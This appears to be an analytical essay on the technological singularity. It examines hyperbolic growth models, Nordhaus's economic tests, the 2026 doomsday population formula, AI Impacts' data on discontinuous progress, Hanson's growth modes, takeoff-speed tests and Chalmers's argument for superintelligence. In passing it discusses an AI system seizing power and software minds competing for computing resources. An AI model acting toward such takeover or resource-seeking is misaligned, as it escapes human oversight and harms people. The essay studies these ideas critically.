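| φ | X after t years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
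| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 10 | 20 | 40 | never |
| ½ | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | never |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | never |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | year 10 |

When φ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Most of the growth comes at the end, with X reaching 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 and 1,000 after 9.99.

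Early on, anyone with noisy data and an uncertain starting point could easily mistake one of these curves for another. After five years X is 2 with φ at 2, about 1.65 with φ at 1 and about 1.56 with φ at ½. Five years later X is infinite with φ at 2 and still below 3 with the other two values.

The singularity can still be far off when φ is above 1. With the same starting growth rate, it is 100 years away if φ is 1.1 and 1,000 years away if φ is 1.01.

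Steadily shrinking doubling times don't guarantee a finite-time singularity either. Sandberg discusses double exponential growth, given by dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, in which the relative growth rate keeps rising but X is finite at every date. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and the sum of that series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. If we square the logarithm, the equation looks similar and relative growth still keeps rising, but X reaches infinity at a finite date.

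### Where the known models fall

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes double-exponential growth. In Sandberg's account of the mathematics, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which by itself gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil also assumes that the resources for computation grow exponentially, so the relative growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially. Knowledge then grows extremely fast but remains finite at every date, including 2045.

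This depends on Kurzweil's assumption that the resources for computation grow independently of knowledge. Sandberg sees no clear reason why greater knowledge would not increase them, and if it did, the model would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 in theory, and he thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out faster growth.

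In the economist Michael Kremer's model of population, φ equals 2. Kremer assumes that more people have more ideas, so the relative growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumes that people stay at subsistence level, so better technology feeds more people instead of making each one richer. The relative growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. Kremer found that this held in the historical record.

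Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled a community of computer scientists that includes machines. Machines are added on a fixed yearly budget, and as the community grows, computing power per dollar doubles more quickly. The model has a finite-time singularity whose date depends on the budget. In Sandberg's calculation, cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the singularity from under five years after the first near-human machines to a little over twenty.

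*Against the singularity hypothesis* reports that in Bostrom's takeoff model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The growth equation reproduces these figures when φ is about 1.8. The first doubling alone would show fast growth but give little sign that intelligence would become infinite within the next eleven months.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) changes the exponent φ to 2 once AI equals its human designers and takes over the design work. Until then, the designers' intelligence is constant and AI grows exponentially. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that humans start 100 times ahead. AI catches up after about ten years, and in the model it becomes infinite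 2.2 years later.

In this model, data from the human-led period can't be used to predict what comes next, because growth before the handover is exponential whatever φ turns out to be afterwards, as Kendiukhov recognises. Anyone who extrapolates a straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore assuming that the process behind it won't change, and so is anyone who uses the same line to argue that nothing dramatic will happen. If the handover were gradual, though, the curve might start to bend upwards beforehand, which would give some warning.

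The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's model is Type I, while those of Kremer, Solomonoff, Bostrom and Kendiukhov are Type II.

One advantage of Type II as a definition is that it still applies if we replace X by its square or its logarithm. A curve that becomes infinite at year 10 does so in all three cases, whereas exponential growth becomes a straight line when we take logarithms and no longer accelerates. Kendiukhov recommends Type II, under the name "strong singularity", because it avoids arguments about how much intelligence is enough. An infinite value exceeds every threshold, so a strong singularity would also satisfy any other definition.

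That holds only if the thresholds concern the same quantity. An infinitely fast processor could still lack social skill or practical judgement. The definition also can't apply to a scale with a maximum, such as Legg and Hutter's. Kendiukhov accepts that nothing physical can reach infinity, so if the word "singularity" required a Type II singularity, no singularity could ever happen.

Some economists go further and reject the equations themselves. Sandberg describes a paper that excludes φ above 1 because knowledge would become infinite in the future, and φ below 1 because knowledge would have started from nothing at a definite time in the past. This leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that an abstract model need not hold for all time. I think this is right, because a formula can describe several decades accurately and be wrong afterwards.

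### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can look for signs that growth is about to take off without requiring it to become infinite. Nordhaus defines a singularity, for practical purposes, as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

He starts by observing that production takes labour, energy and materials as well as information, and that people also need physical goods such as food. The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. People spend a growing share of their money on whatever is becoming cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

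If firms can easily substitute computers and software for workers, they use more computing as it gets cheaper. Because the economy also produces computers, more output means more computers, which in turn raise output further. If substitution is difficult, labour becomes the bottleneck, and further improvements in computing eventually make little difference. Nordhaus simulated easy substitution, using an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. His model is Type I because growth has no upper limit but is finite in every year.

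Nordhaus first tested consumers' behaviour, using American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. If consumers were driving the economy towards rapid growth, the categories with the fastest-falling prices would take a rising share of spending. Overall, their share fell slightly, causing a drag on growth of only about 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception, with falling prices and a rising share. But in his model consumer demand can't produce a singularity on its own, so the tests of production matter more.

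| What Nordhaus looked for in production | What he found in American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| A rising share of income going to capital | A rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
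| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, though computers' share has fallen recently | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | No broad sign of it in industries outside information technology | Negative |

For the two positive results, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate when they would reach the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach it in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. He summarises this as 100 years or more, although 2100 was only 83 years away when he wrote. He first circulated the paper in 2015, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published it in 2021.

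The tests make a vague claim checkable, which is rare in this literature. They are much better evidence about the years up to 2015 than about the date of a singularity. Nordhaus gets a date by extending past trends at their past rates, an exercise he himself calls "primitive", but in his own theory the process speeds up.

Nordhaus also tests for only one route, in which information replaces labour across the whole economy. In Solomonoff's and Kendiukhov's models, the feedback occurs within research. AI could speed up AI research for some time before capital's share of national income changed noticeably, so Nordhaus's indicators might detect that kind of acceleration late or not at all.

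Computing power per dollar rose enormously during the same decades that productivity growth fell. Anyone who says that computing is what accelerates therefore needs a further argument to draw conclusions about the economy, and presumably about human life as a whole.

### The population formula for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their formula for world population in *Science* in 1960. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, they thought that humans might be exceptional because people communicate and cooperate. In most species crowding slows growth, but more people might solve more problems and so make room for still more people. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of population that covered almost two thousand years:

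population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is almost 1, so population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Willms writes the model as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k), with k close to 1, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* That is the growth equation with φ close to 2, as in Kremer's model. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner reached the same year by setting φ to exactly 2 and using only the population and growth rate of 1972, about 3.7 billion and 1.9% a year. Dividing 1 by the growth rate gives 54 years, and 1972 plus 54 is 2026.

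The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday. The fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Time reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and wanted an attention-getting way to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble.

The table compares the formula with the dates Johansen and Sornette give for each billion. The last count comes from Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), a Polish report published on the day itself.

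| Year | People, in billions | Formula, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 |
| November 2026 | 8.3 | infinite |

For a generation after 1960, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. A list on Stuart Umpleby's website includes two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms finds population still ahead in 1994. IBTimes UK says it began to fall behind in about 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the change to around 2000. The small differences probably come from different data.

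The growth rate had started falling much earlier, after peaking at 2.1% a year in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. The formula gives growth of only 1.7% for 1970, so population stayed above the formula's prediction for a while even as its growth slowed. From about 1980 the formula predicted growth above the 2.1% peak, while the real rate was falling. In 1987 the formula would still have looked accurate to someone who compared only the totals, although the acceleration had ended seventeen years before.

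This suggests judging any claim of acceleration by the growth rate as well as the level, because a quantity that has stopped accelerating can stay above an accelerating curve for years.

The feedback failed at a step the formula left out. People kept communicating and inventing, and they could feed more children, but they chose to have fewer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Interia cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. An intelligence explosion also needs several steps to keep working. Better machines have to produce better designs, and someone has to build, power and test what they design. We can't tell from a good fit to past data which of those steps might fail.

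A good fit doesn't determine the date very well either. Johansen and Sornette tried fixed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and each curve captured the recent acceleration. When they left the date free, the best fit put it at 2078, with φ at about 1.5 instead of 2. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a date near 2100. The later the curve reaches infinity, the more easily a small change in the exponent can compensate for a change in the date.

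Johansen and Sornette still think such dates are meaningful. After adding oscillations to the curve, they arrive at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic output. They don't expect either to become infinite. They treat a singularity in a formula as an idealisation that indicates "an important transition or change of regime", like the freezing of water. They attribute the slowdown since 1970 to the limits that smooth out any real transition. The slowdown began about 80 years before their date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, and they suggest the transition has already begun.

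If a growth law reaches infinity at a certain date, something must replace that law before then, so the date limits how long the old pattern can last. Sandberg makes a similar comparison with theories of gravity, where an infinite value shows where the theory stops applying, but nobody rejects the theory because of it.

But these assumptions make a change of regime mathematically certain, so seeing one does little to confirm the account. It would be more impressive if Johansen and Sornette could say whether the new regime will be a population of superhuman minds, a long stagnation, a collapse or something else. In a model of city growth that Sandberg describes, φ above 1 leads to collapse unless innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. The historical acceleration may not require a single hyperbolic law, since Hanson fits world output better with a few eras of exponential growth.

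The population growth rate has been falling gradually for more than fifty years. If this decline counts as the change of regime, then the finite-time singularity marked the end of an acceleration, and this happened without superintelligence.

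## What is discontinuous about a singularity?

Eden describes the discontinuity as a turning point in human history, which may last from a few hours to several decades. He also compares it to the centre of a black hole, where physical quantities become infinite, and to the boundary around a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. These are different kinds of break, and a graph that suddenly leaps upwards is yet another. "Discontinuity" therefore has at least four senses:

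- a formula gives an infinite or undefined value at some date
- a measured trend jumps or bends
- human history breaks with its past, so that life can't continue as before
- people can't predict what happens beyond some date

Any of these can happen without the others. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Despite this jump in size, the ship lost money for years and human affairs went on much as before.

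### Infinite values in a formula

We test a formula for a discontinuity by looking for a date at which it has no finite value, such as t = 1 in 1/(1 − t). Walsh (2016) uses this formula in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to argue that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. Many proponents argue only for exponential growth, as in 2^t, which has a finite value and slope at every date. Walsh's objection is correct for their claims, but not for models with a finite-time singularity.

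Walsh also points out that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale of measurement. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove an infinite value, but other changes of scale can create one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and at time t the best program has an intelligence of t, so it improves steadily and becomes perfect at t = 1. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the best program scores 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinity at t = 1. Every player keeps the same rank, but the curve now has a mathematical singularity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that this infinity would mean a real intelligence explosion.

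An infinite value therefore means little unless there is a good reason to use the scale it is measured on. Counting people gives us a natural scale for population, but we have no similar scale for intelligence.

In a 2005 talk, Vinge used a looser mathematical analogy. He described a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing has to become infinite there. On this reading, a sharp corner in a line counts as a singularity, because the slope changes abruptly even though the height does not.

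Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" has a more exact meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The function 1/z has a *pole* at zero, meaning its size grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. The growth equation with φ = 2 also leads to a pole. The function e^(1/z) has an *essential singularity* at zero. It goes to infinity as z approaches zero through positive numbers, and to zero as z approaches through negative numbers. Along the imaginary axis, its size stays at 1 while its value circles endlessly.

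Taken literally, an essential singularity in history would be a point near which the outcome depends on the direction of approach, rather than runaway growth. That reading fits Good's remark that the same explosion might lead to Utopia or extermination, but there is no sign that Ulam or von Neumann intended it.

### Jumps in a measured trend

A trend has a jump if a new value arrives much earlier than past progress would lead us to expect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years. The group, which studies how AI might develop, last substantially updated its findings in 2020. Its measure is:

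jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers use a similar calculation when past progress was exponential. They call a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, which is a matter of judgement.

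Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump equivalent to ten or more years of progress, and 12 had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
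| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
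| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally than in their sample. Several famous advances caused no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in the quantities the researchers checked. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, and the ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018.

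The size of a jump depends greatly on which quantity is measured. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. The fastest ships took over a week, so the telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, yet they may not have been any cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cause a jump therefore needs to specify which quantity will jump.

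Gradual progress can also produce a jump if it has to cross a threshold before it matters. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles are an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone who followed the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump, so a discontinuity in a trend need not be surprising.

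Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend we compare it with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of the largest Royal Navy ships had grown more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, and even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve passed every possible size soon afterwards. In fact, no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

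An accelerating curve need not lead to a discontinuity, because a discontinuity is a jump relative to the growth we expected. If superintelligence arrives exactly when the curve predicts, there is no jump relative to that curve, however abrupt the change seems to the people living through it. There is a jump only if we expected slower growth. AI Impacts normally expects linear or exponential progress, and on that basis it counted eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships and six in their weight. Measured against the hyperbola, none of these jumps exceeds ten years of progress.

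### Changes in the rate of growth

A trend's growth rate can change without a jump in its level. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before the superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The clearest effect of the printing press on the number of books in Western Europe was also a change of rate, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Grace found fairly sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

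Hanson's singularities are bends of this kind. The May 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world output with three eras of exponential growth.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

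The last row looks odd because world output has been doubling about every 15 years, and nobody dates the Industrial Revolution to 2020. Hanson's explanation is that the world was still in the middle of a long transition. He combines an old mode x with a new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A very large value of the parameter *a* gives an almost instant switch to the faster mode, and a value just above zero gives a very slow one. The best fit is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In this model, then, the change to industry is a long, gradual transition, although it is famous as a break in economic history.

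Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. It missed the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode model. The three-mode model should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters, but the gap is still large.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson calls the transitions to farming and industry singularities. By his rounded figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry. He concludes that another transition of this size would make the economy double every week to a month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper, which gives about nine days and five and a half weeks.

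He thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do most human mental work, even if they are no smarter than people. To explain how this could happen suddenly, he compares jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If a great many jobs lie at nearly the same height, a small gain in ability would let machines do all of them.

Two past transitions are not much evidence for a third, and the data are weak. Hanson has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that elaborate mathematics adds much to informal argument when the data are this bad.

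The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a test based on how abruptly growth speeds up. According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow much faster than it ever has.

A takeoff can pass this test and still lead to infinite output. With φ = 2, output doubles whenever the time left until the singularity halves. The four-year doubling therefore runs from eight years before the singularity to four years before it, and the one-year doubling from two years before to one. The first ends two years before the second begins, so the economy passes the test, as does any curve from the growth equation with φ between 1 and 3. A takeoff is "slow" in this sense if growth itself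 gives people some warning.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and later ones have taken 20 years or more. The Industrial Revolution was slow by the same four-to-one standard, because a doubling of about 200 years ended in 1765, almost a century before the first 40-year doubling began. The same event can therefore be both a singularity in Hanson's sense and a slow takeoff in Christiano's.

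World output may not be the right thing to measure, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually for years while its share of the economy was too small to affect the total. A commenter on that piece replies with a simple model in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much, so total output nearly doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest.

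The reply depends on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced an eighth as much as people. AI would have added only about 12% to output over the previous four years, so the takeoff would fail the test. A test based on output would also fail to detect an AI system that seized power before it had contributed much to the economy.

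### A break in human history

Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, concerns human affairs "as we know them". To test for such a break, we first need to agree on which features of human life would have to end, because otherwise almost any large change could count. These features might include people making the most important decisions, most adults having to work for a living, and everyone growing old and dying.

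The test also needs a time limit, because slow change can add up to an unrecognisable world without a break at any point. Hanson is surely right that the modern economy would stupefy a Roman merchant, but two thousand years separate us from that merchant, and for most of that time children lived much as their parents had.

A small change in ability may be enough to cause a singularity. Eden quotes Sandberg's remark that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" is why humans left the other apes behind. If so, a graph of ability might show nothing unusual when the consequences became enormous.

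A technology can also advance abruptly without changing how most people live. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Most Egyptians presumably went on farming during the century of pyramid building.

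Whether superintelligence would be a discontinuity also depends on the timescale. Chaisson denies that it would be one, but he is comparing it with the whole history of the cosmos. Eden's definition refers to human history, and a historian could accept everything Chaisson says about galaxies and still call superintelligence the greatest break in that history.

### Can anyone foresee what comes after?

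The argument for a prediction horizon starts with an analogy to chess. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play equally well by making those moves yourself. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict every move. A superintelligence would outperform us in nearly every field, including science, politics and the design of further minds. Its inventions and decisions would shape what happened next, so we could not foresee the course of events.

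The usual reply is that we can foresee the result without foreseeing the moves. A beginner who plays the world chess champion can't predict the champion's twentieth move, but can be almost certain of losing. The result becomes more certain as the difference in skill grows.

This works well for chess because we know what the champion is trying to do. To predict what a superintelligence would bring about, we would need to know its goals, or find results that follow from a wide range of goals. Hutter tries the second approach, arguing that in a world of many competing software minds, those that seek more computing power will tend to spread while the others die out. Most of the survivors will therefore compete for resources, whatever goals their designers gave them. He may be wrong, especially if one mind or government controls everything, a possibility he also considers. But his argument doesn't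 require knowing what any of these minds will invent.

The reply seems to rule out complete ignorance of what follows a singularity. Vinge himself made a more modest claim in 2005, when he described it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". If we knew nothing about it, we also couldn't call the singularity a danger or a blessing. Eden says we cannot understand or foresee what follows, but he also expects amplified humans to overcome disease and hunger.

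Forecasts nearly always get less accurate as they reach further ahead, so a prediction horizon has to be a sharp drop in accuracy at a particular date. Once that date had passed, people could check whether ten-year forecasts on a fixed set of questions had suddenly become much less accurate than earlier ten-year forecasts. Until then, we can only ask whether the reasoning behind a forecast would still hold once smarter minds existed. The reasoning behind an eclipse forecast probably would, but the reasoning behind a forecast of next decade's best-selling medicine might not.

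### The comparison with black holes

Eden says the term "singularity" appears to come from black holes and not from mathematics. That can't be right for von Neumann, who died in 1957, ten years before the physicist John Wheeler popularised the name "black hole". The claim fits Vinge better, but in his 2005 talk he gave both mathematics and physics as sources of the analogy. The two sources are hard to separate because a black hole's singularity is where the equations of general relativity give infinite values.

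Eden also draws separate analogies with two parts of a black hole. The singular point, at the centre, is where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite, and he compares it with the failure of our measures of intelligence. The *event horizon* is a boundary some distance out from which not even light can return, and he compares it with our inability to foresee what follows.

Nothing becomes infinite at a black hole's event horizon, and if the black hole is large enough, an astronaut could fall through without noticing anything unusual. If the comparison with a technological singularity holds, people might pass a point of no return without knowing it, long before there was any superintelligence. Hutter thinks a singularity may already be unavoidable. He compares us to a spaceship that is close to a black hole and could escape in principle, but whose engines are too weak.

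The event horizon is a poor model for a limit on prediction, though. It prevents people outside from observing what happens inside, but physicists can still calculate what would happen to a falling astronaut until very near the centre. Nobody can observe even tomorrow, so all our knowledge of the future comes from reasoning. A prediction horizon would have to make that reasoning fail, which an event horizon doesn't do. A prediction horizon would also move ahead of people as they approached it, because people in 2040 will know far more about 2041 than we do.

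### The view from inside

Whether a change looks abrupt can also depend on the observer. Hutter imagines a society of intelligent software living in a simulated world, with biological humans outside. He distinguishes a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion.

He quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that shows the difference. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI researchers that run on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

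The process is a finite-time singularity in outside time, but ordinary exponential growth in the researchers' own time. For them, every doubling still takes two years. After ten doublings, they have lived through 20 years of steady progress and think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, while less than four years have passed outside. People outside are then about a day and a half from the infinite value, but the researchers still have endlessly many two-year doublings ahead of them.

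If their whole world speeds up with them, the researchers can't tell that anything has changed unless they look out and see our world slowing down. Hutter calls this the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own clock, while a distant observer sees them slow down and never quite disappear.

A speed explosion does not by itself make anyone more intelligent. Hutter works through what happens if only one side speeds up:

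- If the mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions improve. But it learns less about the world per hour of its own time.
- If the surroundings speed up and the mind doesn't, it gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

Both kinds of gain have limits. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, players could soon learn to play perfectly, and a billionfold increase in speed would not make them any better.

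People outside might not recognise an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record what the software minds were doing and play it back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record the activity, and they could measure only general physical properties such as heat. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very efficient society might look like noise too. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable.

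Hutter's argument probably goes too far. He calls his scenarios caricatures, and he expects that any real society of software would contain faster and slower minds, which could compare themselves with one another. A mind that became more intelligent could also notice that it could now solve problems that it couldn't a year before. But the argument does show that whether a change is discontinuous depends on who observes it. People who used implants to become a little more intelligent every year might feel no break, while those who declined the implants might find the world incomprehensible.

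### How long can a discontinuity last?

A formula reaches an infinite value at a single instant, but the other kinds of break can take time, and writers disagree widely about how much. Vinge's hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious signs beforehand, and his soft takeoff takes years. AI Impacts gives Bostrom's categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Eden includes changes spread over decades. In Hanson's account, the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry took a few centuries.

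Hanson compares each transition with the growth that preceded it. The transitions to farming and industry both took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Farming took a few millennia to arrive, but output under hunting took over 200,000 years to double, so the change looks like a sharp corner on a graph of that era. By this standard, the next transition would have to take much less than 15 years. Hanson suggests that if it were as gradual, relative to earlier growth, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs.

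A change that takes ten years looks like a jump in data recorded once a century and like a slope in data recorded daily. Anyone who claims that a trend is discontinuous therefore has to state the interval between measurements.

A human lifetime seems the natural unit for judging whether a change is a break in human history. If everything on the list of familiar features ended within 20 years, most adults would live through the change, and much of what they had learned would become useless. Each generation could grow up with the changes its parents had found strange if the process took 200 years instead. Eden's upper limit of several decades is just short enough to count as a break by this standard, although nobody living through such a change could identify the exact day it happened.

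## How do the three characteristics fit together, and can one occur without the others?

The plus signs in Eden's formula can mean either a list or a causal chain. Read as a list, the formula covers any turning point that has all three characteristics, whatever caused each of them. Read as a causal chain, it also requires acceleration to cause superintelligence, and superintelligence to cause the discontinuity.

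Eden seems to lean towards the chain. He describes acceleration as an upward curve that, in many accounts, leads to a discontinuity when extended into the future, and he compares the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon. In Good's argument, by contrast, the ultraintelligent machine comes first, and progress speeds up because the machine designs better machines. One could combine the two orders into a loop in which faster progress produces better minds, which then speed up progress further.

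The list reading includes some odd cases. Suppose that over the next few centuries fusion power speeds up economic growth, a slow breeding programme produces people far more intelligent than anyone today, and a pandemic then destroys every government. All three characteristics are present, but the intelligent people did not cause the discontinuity, and hardly anyone would call this a technological singularity. The chain reading excludes this case, but under it the definition applies only if certain causal claims are true, so people who disagree about those claims will also disagree about whether the term applies.

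### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Chalmers spells out the link from AI to superintelligence more fully than Good did. His argument moves from AI (human level) through AI+ (above the best human) to AI++ (superintelligence), and it has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

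Each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Most software is like this. He notes that biological reproduction isn't, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy isn't a more intelligent one.

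Chalmers reconstructs Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator by some margin δ. Chalmers assumes a *proportionality thesis* that when a designer's intelligence rises by some proportion, its ability to create intelligent machines rises by the same proportion. AI₁ can then design an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can design an AI₃, and so on until the machines are superintelligent.

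Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. Getting there takes 49 generations, or 98 years if each design takes two years. Now suppose, as Chalmers does in one example, that each machine also thinks twice as fast as its designer. The second design then takes one year and the third takes six months, so all 49 fit into four years. But if the gains in intelligence shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, so the machines never reach superintelligence, however fast they run.

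Chalmers's argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on acceleration. If each generation of AI improves on the last by a fixed amount δ instead of a fixed percentage, and every generation takes equally long, intelligence rises in a straight line and still reaches AI++ eventually. To support the claim that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

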